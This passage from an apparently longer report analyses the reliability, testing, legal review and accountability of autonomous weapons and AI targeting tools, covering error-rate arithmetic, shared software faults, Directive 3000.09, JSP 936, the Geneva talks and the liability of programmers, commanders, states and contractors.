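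The accounts from March and October can both be true. AI probably did not create the wrong label, but some people may have checked the label less carefully because they expected Maven to check it, an assumption its maker rejects.

Even a small share of wrong entries in target data is dangerous when there are many strikes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one in every thousand approved targets had been a school or clinic still labeled as a military site (an invented rate), planners should have expected to strike about one on the first day, even if every missile hit its assigned target.

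### Errors per thousand lines of code

Programmers also leave errors in their code, which they can reduce but rarely eliminate. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some projects with rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower range would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines, but it needed teams of engineers and a method that Scharre considers unworkable for programs of millions of lines.

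These rates come from a programming handbook published in 2004, so they are only a rough guide to code written now. They still support keeping weapons simple. At 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines, a munition with 50,000 lines of code would have 5 to 25 errors.

The error rates do not measure how much harm the errors would do. Thousands of errors may affect only a maintenance screen, but the Patriot failed to track a Scud missile because a program lacked a few calls to one routine.

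### Damage potential

Scharre, who wrote his study at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes judging a weapon by how much harm it could do if it went wrong. He defines damage potential as the damage an autonomous weapon could do before a person was able to correct it. It depends on several factors:

- the inherent hazard, which is greater for 2,000-pound bombs than for a taser, and greater for a weapon that targets people than for one that targets radars;
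- the time between the failure and its correction;
- the speed at which the weapon attacks;
- the amount of ammunition it carries;
- its geographic reach.

A force also has to add up the damage potential of all the identical weapons in use, because a flaw in one is probably in the others too.

Scharre gives no formula, but the number of wrong attacks can be estimated. Suppose a fault makes every attack a mistake. Let s be the number of attacks per hour, t the hours until someone corrects the fault, a the number of shots each weapon carries, and N the number of identical weapons that fail. The largest possible number of wrong attacks is then

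N × (the smaller of a and s × t)

The table applies this to an invented force of 40 weapons. The reusable drones carry six missiles each and can attack four times an hour.

| Weapon | Wrong attacks by one weapon | Wrong attacks by all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator approves each attack and sees the result before the next | 1 | 40 |
| Drone whose supervisor needs half an hour to notice and intervene | 2 | 80 |
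| Drone out of contact for three hours | 6, when it runs out of missiles | 240 |
| Munition that destroys itself in its first attack | 1 | 40 |

A weapon's hazard determines how much harm each attack does, and its reach determines how many wrong targets it can find. A short-range drone might run out of targets while it still had missiles.

In the first row, the operator does not prevent the first mistake. Scharre makes the same point about human control in general, because people often notice a failure only after it has happened. The operator can stop the second and third mistakes, but only if news of the first arrives before they approve another attack. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit targets at an average rate of more than 40 an hour. If a systematic error in the target list had taken three hours to discover, they would have hit about 125 more targets, even with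 a person approving each one.

Damage potential is a useful measure for weapons that attack the wrong thing, but it works less well for defensive weapons, which can also do harm by failing to fire. At Dhahran, the Patriot did not fire, and an enemy missile did all the damage. A buyer of a defensive system should also ask how many people depend on it and how long a fault could go unnoticed.

### One fault in a thousand weapons

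The date-line failure was a common-mode failure, in which many units fail in the same way because they share a fault. This danger may not show up at all in the average number of errors.

Suppose a force launches 1,000 weapons in one operation, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. The errors might be independent, as when a random component fails in one weapon and has no effect on the rest. Or all the weapons might share a software fault, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the day's conditions trigger it. The expected number of errors is one in both cases:

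- Independent: 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1
- Shared: 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1

But the possible results are very different.

| Result of one operation | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon errs | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Exactly one errs | 36.8% | 0 |
| More than one but not all err | 26.4% | 0 |
| All 1,000 err | Practically zero (1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰) | 0.1% |

If errors were independent, a commander would see a mistake in most operations and could prepare for it. Weapons with a shared fault would work perfectly in nearly every operation, so the force would have little reason to doubt them. But if the force launched such an operation every day, the chance of at least one complete failure within a year would be about 31 percent (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵).

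A thousand wrong attacks on one day could also do more harm than the same number spread over years. A government can apologise for one mistaken strike on a neighbour's radar, but the neighbour could easily mistake hundreds of strikes for the start of a war. Scharre warns of unintended escalation and of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

Real weapons fall between these extremes. If they operate in different places, the condition that triggers a shared fault may affect only some of them. A force can also use two different programs, each in 500 weapons. If the two programs' faults were independent, the chance of all 1,000 weapons failing together would drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, although the chance of one half failing would be about 1 in 500. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that the faults would be independent.

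People can also make the same mistake at the same time. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the computer, and many officers planning strikes on Iran relied on the same target database. Replacing software with people therefore does not make errors independent, though soldiers differ from one another more than copies of a program do.

### Repairing every copy at once

A fault in shared software can affect every weapon that runs it, but programmers can correct the fault once and send the update to every weapon. By contrast, if 1,000 weapons have worn parts, mechanics have to inspect each one, and retraining 1,000 soldiers can take months and succeed unevenly.

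Suppose the weapons in a force share a fault, and the conditions that trigger it arise in one place at a time, so that one weapon makes a mistake each day. At Dhahran, the corrected software arrived 15 days after the Israeli data reached Alabama. If the shared fault were fixed as quickly, the force would make about 15 mistakes and then no more of that kind. If the weapons instead made independent errors at the same rate, with no common cause to repair, the force would make 365 in a year.

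This advantage depends on the first failure happening early enough to warn of the others, and on somebody recognising it as a failure. The F-22s all reached the date line together, so there was no early failure to serve as a warning. Software that fails at a particular date or time could disable a whole force before anyone began to look for the cause.

Corrected software then has to be installed on the weapons. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict with Iraq, and each installation took a battery out of action for at least one or two hours. A commander expecting missiles has a reason to delay the installation. A munition already in flight with no radio link cannot receive the update.

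Updates can introduce shared faults as well as remove them. If Skeel's account is correct, the routine that made the Patriot's clock conversion more accurate also made the old error dangerous. A force can reduce this risk by updating a few weapons first and watching them, but the others then go longer without the fix.

Target data can be repaired in the same way. Correcting the school's entry once in the main database would have corrected it for everyone who planned strikes from there. The analyst's discovery did no good because it was in a separate system. After the attack, according to Hindustan Times, Palantir built tools to search the underlying intelligence again for facts that would disqualify a target.

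In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role in improving target data, while warning against relying on it without human oversight. Targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software could compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any conflicts to a person. Such a check could have flagged the school at Minab, which, as Albergotti notes, appeared in Iranian business listings. It would not protect a school too new to appear on any public map.

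## What testing and legal review can establish before use

Checks on target data can run before every mission, but a government decides much earlier whether a weapon is fit for service, based mainly on tests and a legal review. Engineers divide the testing into verification, which compares the system with its specification (S in Zave and Jackson's terms), and validation, which compares the specification with the real need. Validation involves checking that the assumptions about the environment (K) are true and that the requirements (R) are what the users need.

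### Which errors each can catch

The table sorts some of the earlier failures by the check that could have exposed them. People decided to attack in the Aegis, Tornado and school cases.

| Error | Could verification catch it? | Could validation catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Students compare cosines instead of angles in a launch program | Yes, with enough inputs | Yes, but more slowly |
| The Patriot's clock drifts over 100 hours | Only if a test runs for many hours, and the designers expected a few | Yes, if testers run the battery for as long as crews did in the Gulf |
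| The Aegis display has no sign that an aircraft is climbing | No, the display met its specification | Yes, in trials with crews under pressure |
| The Patriot's criteria fit a Tornado coming in to land | No | Yes, if a friendly jet with a dead transponder flies the approach |
| A tank detector responds to tracks | No, if the test pictures come from the same collection | Yes, if somebody brings a bulldozer |
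| A building on a naval base becomes a school | No | No, unless somebody checks the entry again before the strike |

Verification is easier than validation because testers have a document to compare the program with, and computers can do much of the comparing. Validation depends on someone thinking of cases like the dead transponder or the bulldozer, so testers need help from people who know the setting, such as the pilots who will fly past the battery.

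### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean run leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on a weapon's failure rate is about 1 percent, or 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A weapon with a failure rate above 1 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound by more than half.

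| Trials | Upper bound if none fails | Upper bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

(With only 3 trials the shortcut 3/n is useless, so the first row uses the full formula.)

Ukraine's test of guidance modules in September 2026 belongs in the first row. A module passed if it hit its target vehicle in two of three attempts, a result compatible with a miss rate as high as 86 percent. The test may be good enough for choosing cheap drones, since a miss mostly wastes a drone, but it would be very poor evidence that a weapon rarely attacks civilians.

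The Patriot's problem in 2003, mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles, lies near the other end of the table. A test of 3,000 tracks without an error would have supported an error rate of 1 in 1,000. At most 2.5 million encounters were possible in that war, and at that rate 2,500 of them would have ended in such a mistake. At 20 live flights a day, testers would need more than four years to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

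These figures hold only for conditions like those of the trials. Suppose a drone passes 300 trials in clear weather, but one mission in ten takes place in fog, where it attacks the wrong object one time in five. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2 percent, double the 1 percent limit that the trials seemed to support. The trials must also be separate events, so 300 video frames of the same lorry are closer to one trial than to 300.

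Testers can treat each set of conditions separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Fog or clear, day or night, and town or country make eight combinations, which require 2,400 trials at 300 each. Ten conditions with two options each would require 307,200. An enemy who discovers that the drone fails in smoke can also make sure that most of its missions take place in smoke, and its average test results would then no longer reflect its performance in combat.

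### Crews who knew what was coming

In 1988, the year the Vincennes shot down the airliner, US government auditors criticised the Navy's tests of Aegis. Crews in those tests could infer the direction, timing and type of the threat.

Real crews have to work out all of this for themselves. Such a test also reveals little about false alarms, because when everything that approaches the ship is an attacker, a crew that fires at everything gets a perfect score. To measure how often a crew or a computer shoots at the wrong aircraft, testers have to include airliners and friendly jets, and run many watches in which nothing hostile appears. Such testing is expensive and dull, but it resembles most of a deployment.

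A test in which an attack is certain to come can't reveal the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators blamed for the shootdown of the airliner. But the auditors' finding doesn't prove that better tests would have prevented it.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Some software has to be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could show that it meets the requirement. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of airliner flight controls aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the test would still take about 34 years.

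Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults, and then extend the curve. The last faults are so rare that collecting enough data to trust the curve would take about as long as testing the software directly. The second is to multiply the failure rates of several separately written programs. That calculation assumes the programs fail independently, and demonstrating this at such low rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

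Few weapons need to be as reliable as an airliner. A munition flies once, and a commander might accept one wrong attack in several thousand. The argument is stronger for defences that stay on all day. Suppose an army wants no more than one wrongful launch in ten month-long campaigns with 60 batteries. That is one in 432,000 hours of operation, and proving it would take about 1.3 million hours without a wrongful launch, or two and a half years with all 60 batteries running. The army would have to expose them to realistic air traffic throughout, and start again after any significant software change.

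### What simulation and proof add

A simulator can run 30,000 engagements in a night, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a passenger jet flying at a live battery. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate in the simulated world. The bound carries over to the real world only if the simulated fog, radar echoes and people resemble real ones. Because of this new domain assumption, simulation is better at finding failures than at certifying that there are none. Engineers can test the assumption by having the simulator predict the results of live trials before they take place. If the predictions are wrong, engineers have little reason to trust the simulator about engagements they cannot stage.

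Formal proof works best for simple limits, because it requires a written rule to check the program against. Engineers may be able to prove that a drone's software never releases a weapon while the computed position is outside the permitted box. They can't prove in the same way that a learned detector recognises launchers, because no formula defines a launcher. A sensible approach is to prove the limits and test the detector within them.

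### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Article 36 review covers the weapon's normal, expected use, so lawyers don't have to consider every possible misuse.

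For a new rifle bullet, the lawyers mainly need to know what wounds it causes. For an autonomous weapon, much of the answer depends on what it will attack, so they also need to know:

- what is in the target profile, and which civilian objects could match it;
- how often the weapon attacked the wrong thing in tests, and in what conditions;
- what it does when a sensor fails, the radio link drops or nothing matches;
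- which limits on area, time and targets the user can set, and how reliably they work.

A lawyer can't properly review a weapon given only a claim that it is "98 percent accurate," because where military vehicles are rare, many of the targets it identifies may still be false alarms. Even with a complete test report, the lawyer has no treaty that states an acceptable error rate. The review also can't determine whether an attack will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target at the time.

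Legal review is often most useful when reviewers approve a weapon only for certain conditions. They might find a Harpy-like munition lawful over open sea but unlawful over a city, where civilian radars could match the signals in its target library. Commanders then have to treat the finding as an instruction, and it protects people only as long as they follow it.

States review their own weapons and rarely publish the results. An outsider usually can't tell whether a government carried out a review, let alone whether the lawyers saw the test data.

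### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires much more than a legal review. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or request input from its operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. That rule is aimed at the kind of confusion over the word "ready" that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

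Testing must be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that a system with AI can be reprogrammed quickly. Many autonomous weapons then need two rounds of approval from three senior officials.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
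| Tests | Plans exist for testing in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions, including enemy action |
| Mistakes | The design and the plan for its use account for risks to non-targets | The makers have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and somebody monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

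Officials have to answer some of these questions while the design can still change. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and the reduction of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but it leaves officials to set the numerical thresholds. Two programme managers could therefore read it in good faith, and one could plan 300 trials while the other planned 30,000.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that a person supervises while they defend crewed ships or bases against objects such as missiles. The Phalanx and a supervised Patriot in automatic mode appear to qualify. There is a case for exempting such defensive weapons, since a ship under missile attack needs them and they have been used for decades. But several of the best-documented mistakes come from systems of this type. These systems must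 still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole, but it is narrower than that suggests, because it covers only the senior approvals and leaves the testing rules in force. Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly stated in 2019, seven years after the review was introduced, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, so the review had not prevented much by then.

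### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive had been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. An unpublished revision could exist. The targeting doctrine of April was also unpublished, and became known only when Bloomberg News reported on it in June. That doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

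The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision would have to contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" systems. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, because testers would have to look beyond those conditions, where brittle systems fail. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days.

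Congress may write parts of the directive into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would codify the senior review and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also create a repository for reports on failures and near misses, which could preserve evidence like the Patriot's close calls of 1991, which Hawley only heard about. The House version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the House had passed its bill, the Senate had not taken up its own, and staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed a final version.

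### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's equivalent, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers all the defence ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, throughout each system's life. Each part of the ministry names a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Teams assess the ethical risks of a project, and the most serious go to senior officials or ministers.

The British approach is better suited to software that influences an attack without being a weapon. JSP 936 covers the kind of software that suggests targets, as Maven does, while Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the American think tank CSIS, argues for closing that gap by treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The American directive is stronger on simple weapons because its definition depends on what a weapon does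 without an operator. A radar-hunting munition that runs on written rules needs no AI, so it may fall outside JSP 936, though Britain would still have to review it under Article 36.

### Fewer people to do the checking

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether autonomous ones have met the standard. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives these figures from a GAO report and adds that staffing later partly recovered. Hegseth projected in his memo that the cuts would save $300 million a year. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds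 by two-thirds, while the Senate bill would give it more to do.

The office exists to question services that want their own weapons to pass, and it can review fewer test plans with 30 people than with 126. A smaller office does not necessarily make the tests themselves worse, because the services run most of them.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons and some still at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that in four projects the requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. In three, the officials did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these problems are, but uncertainty about whether anyone will monitor an autonomous weapon would be serious.

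### Code written by AI

New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the rules treat AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function, developers stay accountable for the code, and each project keeps a record of the models and important datasets it used.

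MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* says that automated tests written by AI need the same review as other code. If a model writes both a program and its tests, and both contain the same misinterpretation of the requirement "hold fire until a new list arrives", the program will pass.

Requiring human review is reasonable, but review takes time. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines of code an hour, she needs 50 hours to review 10,000 lines, which a model can write in far less time. The rules are also mainly about verification, and a reviewer can confirm that the code does what the specification prescribes without having any reason to ask whose radars are in the area.

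### When an update needs a new review

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs new senior approval if it differs so much from the approved version that it falls outside the original approval. Officials look at changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. Smaller changes need enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. Applied to some earlier examples, the rule would probably give these results for a weapon subject to the review:

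| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| A corrected clock conversion | Tests of the safety features, but no new senior review |
| Propane tanks added to the target list | New senior review, because the targets differ |
| The same software moved from the open sea to a busy port | More testing at least, and new approval if the port falls outside the old one |
| A detector retrained on 1,000 new pictures, with the same target classes | Unclear |

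The port is on the list because an assumption can become false even when the code doesn't change, as happened when the Patriot went to Saudi Arabia. If that move had prompted a review, the reviewers might have asked how long the crews would run the computer.

A retrained detector is harder to review because it may respond to different things than it did before. If a force retrains it every day, three under secretaries can't review every version, and trials of different versions can't be pooled. Three hundred trials a night without a failure support an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate of that night's version, no matter how many nights the testing continues. A quicker check is to run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded scenes and have people examine every disagreement. This will find changes in how the detector handles familiar scenes, but not mistakes that both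 versions make. Officials could also approve the retraining procedure as a whole, with fixed target classes and a fixed test that every version must pass. That approval wouldn't cover a weapon that kept learning in flight, because the weapon would change after passing the test.

The Pentagon has moved towards fewer repeat reviews of counter-drone weapons. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

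Repeating identical tests is wasteful when drones are attacking bases, and the memo rightly treats delay as a risk too. But somebody must recognise a new risk before the review that would look for it can begin. In 1991, Patriot officials did not recognise one, even though they had the Israeli measurements.

### The talks in Geneva

All these reviews are national, and governments disagree about whether a treaty should set common rules. The government experts agreed on wording for lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. At their Seventh Review Conference in November, the convention's members gave the group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, but they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty now. Anews reports that the UN Secretary-General had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026, and that 163 states had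 called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee.

The United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that new rules could hold back legitimate technology. The United States has preferred national reviews and non-binding commitments, and argues that autonomy can make attacks more precise, sparing civilians. Britain also used to consider existing law sufficient, but it joined the November consensus, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

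The argument from existing law has some force, because the rules of distinction and proportionality bind people who use autonomous weapons as they bind anyone else. But it relies on states to review their weapons properly, and other states can't check unpublished reviews. The American claim about precision concerns error rates, so test results could support it if governments released them.

The ICRC regretted the outcome in November. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its 2021 position described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Negotiators would have to decide how much is sufficient, just as the American directive's "acceptable levels" requires someone to decide what is acceptable. A number would be hard to agree on, and a state could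 meet it by testing in easy conditions. A more practical rule might require each state to name the conditions in which it has tested a weapon and to forbid its forces from using the weapon in any others.

The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a binding protocol when the group reports in 2028.

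## Whether programmers answer for harm they could have foreseen

A weapon can pass its tests and legal review and still attack the wrong target. Prosecutors, courts and bereaved families then want to know who is responsible, and the person who wrote the faulty rule may have finished work on it years earlier.

McFarland (2016) argues in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* that when engineers program a weapon to make a decision the law regulates, such as whether to treat an object as a target, control and responsibility move from the soldiers who used to make that decision to the people who develop and deploy the system. His account doesn't settle how the two groups should share the responsibility. The weapon has no legal duties, and it "decides" only in the sense that its program starts an action without an operator's command. McFarland also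 suspects that the existing law of war may not be well suited to regulating this new relationship between soldiers and weapons.

### Four tests for a war crime

Marta Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, argues that distance from the battlefield should not automatically excuse programmers. They make crucial decisions about how a weapon will behave, so they may control the chain of events that leads to a crime. She would hold them responsible for risks they could understand and foresee, if preventing those risks was part of their job. She considers programmers only as perpetrators, not as accomplices.

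Suppose a programmer sets the signal tolerance of a munition like the Harpy wide enough to catch an enemy radar whose frequency drifts. She does not realize that a civilian weather radar might fall within the same band. Eight years later, a commander launches the munition in a war, and it destroys a weather radar and kills two technicians.

A court would first ask whether the programmer did what the law forbids. The closest war crime is an indiscriminate attack, which strikes military and civilian objects without distinction, sometimes because the weapon cannot distinguish between them. Courts have treated this as a form of attacking civilians. Additional Protocol I requires the attack to cause death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires only that the accused directed an attack against civilians. Bo thinks programming could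 satisfy either version if the programmer controlled what the weapon did. But this programmer wrote a rule for finding enemy radars, and a court would have to read "directing" very broadly to cover her. The case would be stronger against somebody who built a munition that could not distinguish one radar from another.

The prosecution must also show that she caused the attack. Without the wide tolerance, the weather radar would not have been destroyed, so her work is a cause in the simplest sense, but so is the work of the official who funded the munition. Bo therefore prefers theories of causation that count only foreseeable risks within a person's role. A badly designed algorithm may be the programmer's responsibility, but false labels supplied by others and a jammed radio link usually are not. If an enemy deceives the weapon, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether she could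 have foreseen that kind of deception and protected against it. In the invented case, her responsibility depends largely on whose job it was to check civilian signals.

Limiting responsibility by role protects a junior programmer from being blamed for a whole company's failure. But companies can divide the work so finely that nobody's role includes the risk. When the families of four passengers killed on Iran Air 655 sued in U.S. District Court, in *Nejad v. United States*, they named 12 contractors that had supplied the USS Vincennes or its equipment. Roles also vary between companies. Bo, writing about self-driving cars, suggests that displays and controls fall outside a programmer's duties, but Matt Jaffe argued with his managers at RCA about what the Aegis display should show.

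The third test is the programmer's state of mind. A person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial risk, and negligent if she fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for indiscriminate attacks, but lawyers still dispute whether it is enough under the Rome Statute. Negligence is not enough for a war crime, so a typical specification error, which is an oversight, does not qualify even if any competent colleague would have spotted it. The same oversight in a self-driving car could lead to a charge of negligent homicide.

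It is harder to classify a developer who knows from tests that her detector flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles as targets. She knows it will pick out some civilians, though not which ones. If that knowledge alone made her reckless, almost anyone who had measured a weapon's errors would be reckless too. A more sensible test would be whether she passed the figure on, because a commander who knows it can keep the weapon away from busy roads.

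Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of training data to owe a duty of care over it. This assumption is becoming harder to defend, at least for the general danger that a model that tests well may fail in other conditions. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with the same test score can behave differently outside the test, so professionals have since had little excuse for treating one good score as proof that a model is reliable.

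The law also requires a programmer's conduct to be connected with an armed conflict. Peretko (2015) reports in *The Act of Killing* that McFarland and his co-author Tim McCormack think developing a weapon in peacetime, or in the lead-up to a war, falls outside the required period. Officials who bought the weapon might escape liability for the same reason. Bo replies that programmers sometimes write or upgrade software during a conflict, and that their control continues until their decisions take effect.

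Her point about wartime upgrades is more convincing. The programmer in the example cannot stop the munition and may have changed jobs long ago. But people who retrain a drone's model between missions, as Scaleout proposes, would be working during the war.

The table compares the programmer's oversight with deliberate concealment. In the second case, a programmer discovers during the war that the munition will attack weather radars, hides this, and releases an update that does not fix the fault.

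| Test | Oversight eight years earlier | Known danger, hidden during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Doubtful, because she wrote the rule to find enemy radars | Stronger, although a commander still launches the munition |
| Causation | Depends on whether checking civilian signals was her job | Likely, because she knew of the risk that led to the deaths |
| State of mind | Fails, because she was negligent at most | Reckless, which may not be enough under the Rome Statute |
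| Link to the conflict | Probably fails | Met |

### Programmers as scapegoats

Afonso Seixas Nunes, a scholar of the law of war, warns with good reason that programmers could become scapegoats for what autonomous weapons do. Investigators can recover code from wreckage and point to the faulty line, but a meeting where officials decided against a second sensor may have left no record. A programmer is also easier to punish than a general or a minister.

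So far, though, investigators have tended to blame the person nearest the accident. In 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber, Bo reports, but prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the criminal investigation of the company.

The Navy's report on the Vincennes has the same emphasis, with about 70 references to the captain and none to RCA. *Machine Failing* also counts nearly 20 references to the operators' experience, and nine to the complexity of the system or the shortage of time. Ding explains that military operators usually staff such inquiries and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Counting names is a crude measure, since investigators can criticise a display without naming its maker. But if they never look at the developer, they can't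 establish whether an engineer was careless or had warned of the danger and was overruled.

A person was at the controls in both accidents. If nobody is supervising an autonomous weapon when it attacks, investigators will have to examine other people's actions, and programmers may get the blame that operators used to get.

### The commander and the state

Another view is that the commander who deploys the weapon should answer for the harm, because she chooses the time and place and can find out who lives there. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Peretko points out that the doctrine fits badly when a weapon selects its own targets, because the commander may not know a crime is about to happen. It would need changing, and Peretko doubts whether blaming commanders to that degree would be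 fair. The doctrine also assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do because, as Bo notes, it cannot have the required state of mind.

Prosecutors don't need this doctrine if the commander ordered the launch herself. Suppose lawyers approved a munition only for the open sea in its Article 36 review, and she knowingly launched it over a city. The case for recklessness would be far stronger against her than against the programmer. But if the developers had concealed how often it attacked civilian radars at sea, and she used it there as approved, she would have a good defence.

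A state can also be responsible for what its armed forces do without proof that a particular person committed a crime. State responsibility therefore best fits a typical specification error, which may result from small oversights by dozens of people. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the United States immediately announced that it intended to compensate the families, according to its written pleading at the International Court of Justice. An American judge later observed that it had paid while making a point of not admitting wrongdoing.

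Compensation of this kind helps families who could never prove who was at fault. But it depends on what governments are willing to do, and a payment without an admission doesn't require anyone to examine how the contractor designed the display.

### Suing the manufacturer

In the United States, injured people can sue a manufacturer over a defective design under state law without proving that anyone committed a crime. The Supreme Court gave military contractors a special defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

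David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000. An appeals court overturned the award, and the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify how it had applied the defence. The majority held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

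1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that if contractors could be liable for following the government's design, they would either refuse to build it or charge more. But the defence does not cover everything the government buys. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. The defence also does not cover the way a hatch opens on a stock helicopter ordered by model number, because the government has shown no significant interest in that feature.

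These principles would probably give the following results for the munition. The results concern only the Boyle defence, and the weather radar's owners could face other obstacles.

| What the government and the contractor did | Would the defence protect the contractor? |
|---|---|
| The government approved the exact tolerance, and the contractor built it | Yes, if the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about |
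| The contract required only that the munition find enemy radars, and the contractor chose the tolerance | Probably not, because this resembles the air conditioner |
| The government bought a munition already on the market | Probably not, because this resembles the stock helicopter |
| The government approved a narrow tolerance, but a coding error widened it | No, because the munition did not conform |
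| The government approved the tolerance, and the contractor hid a known match with weather radars | No, because it did not give the warning |

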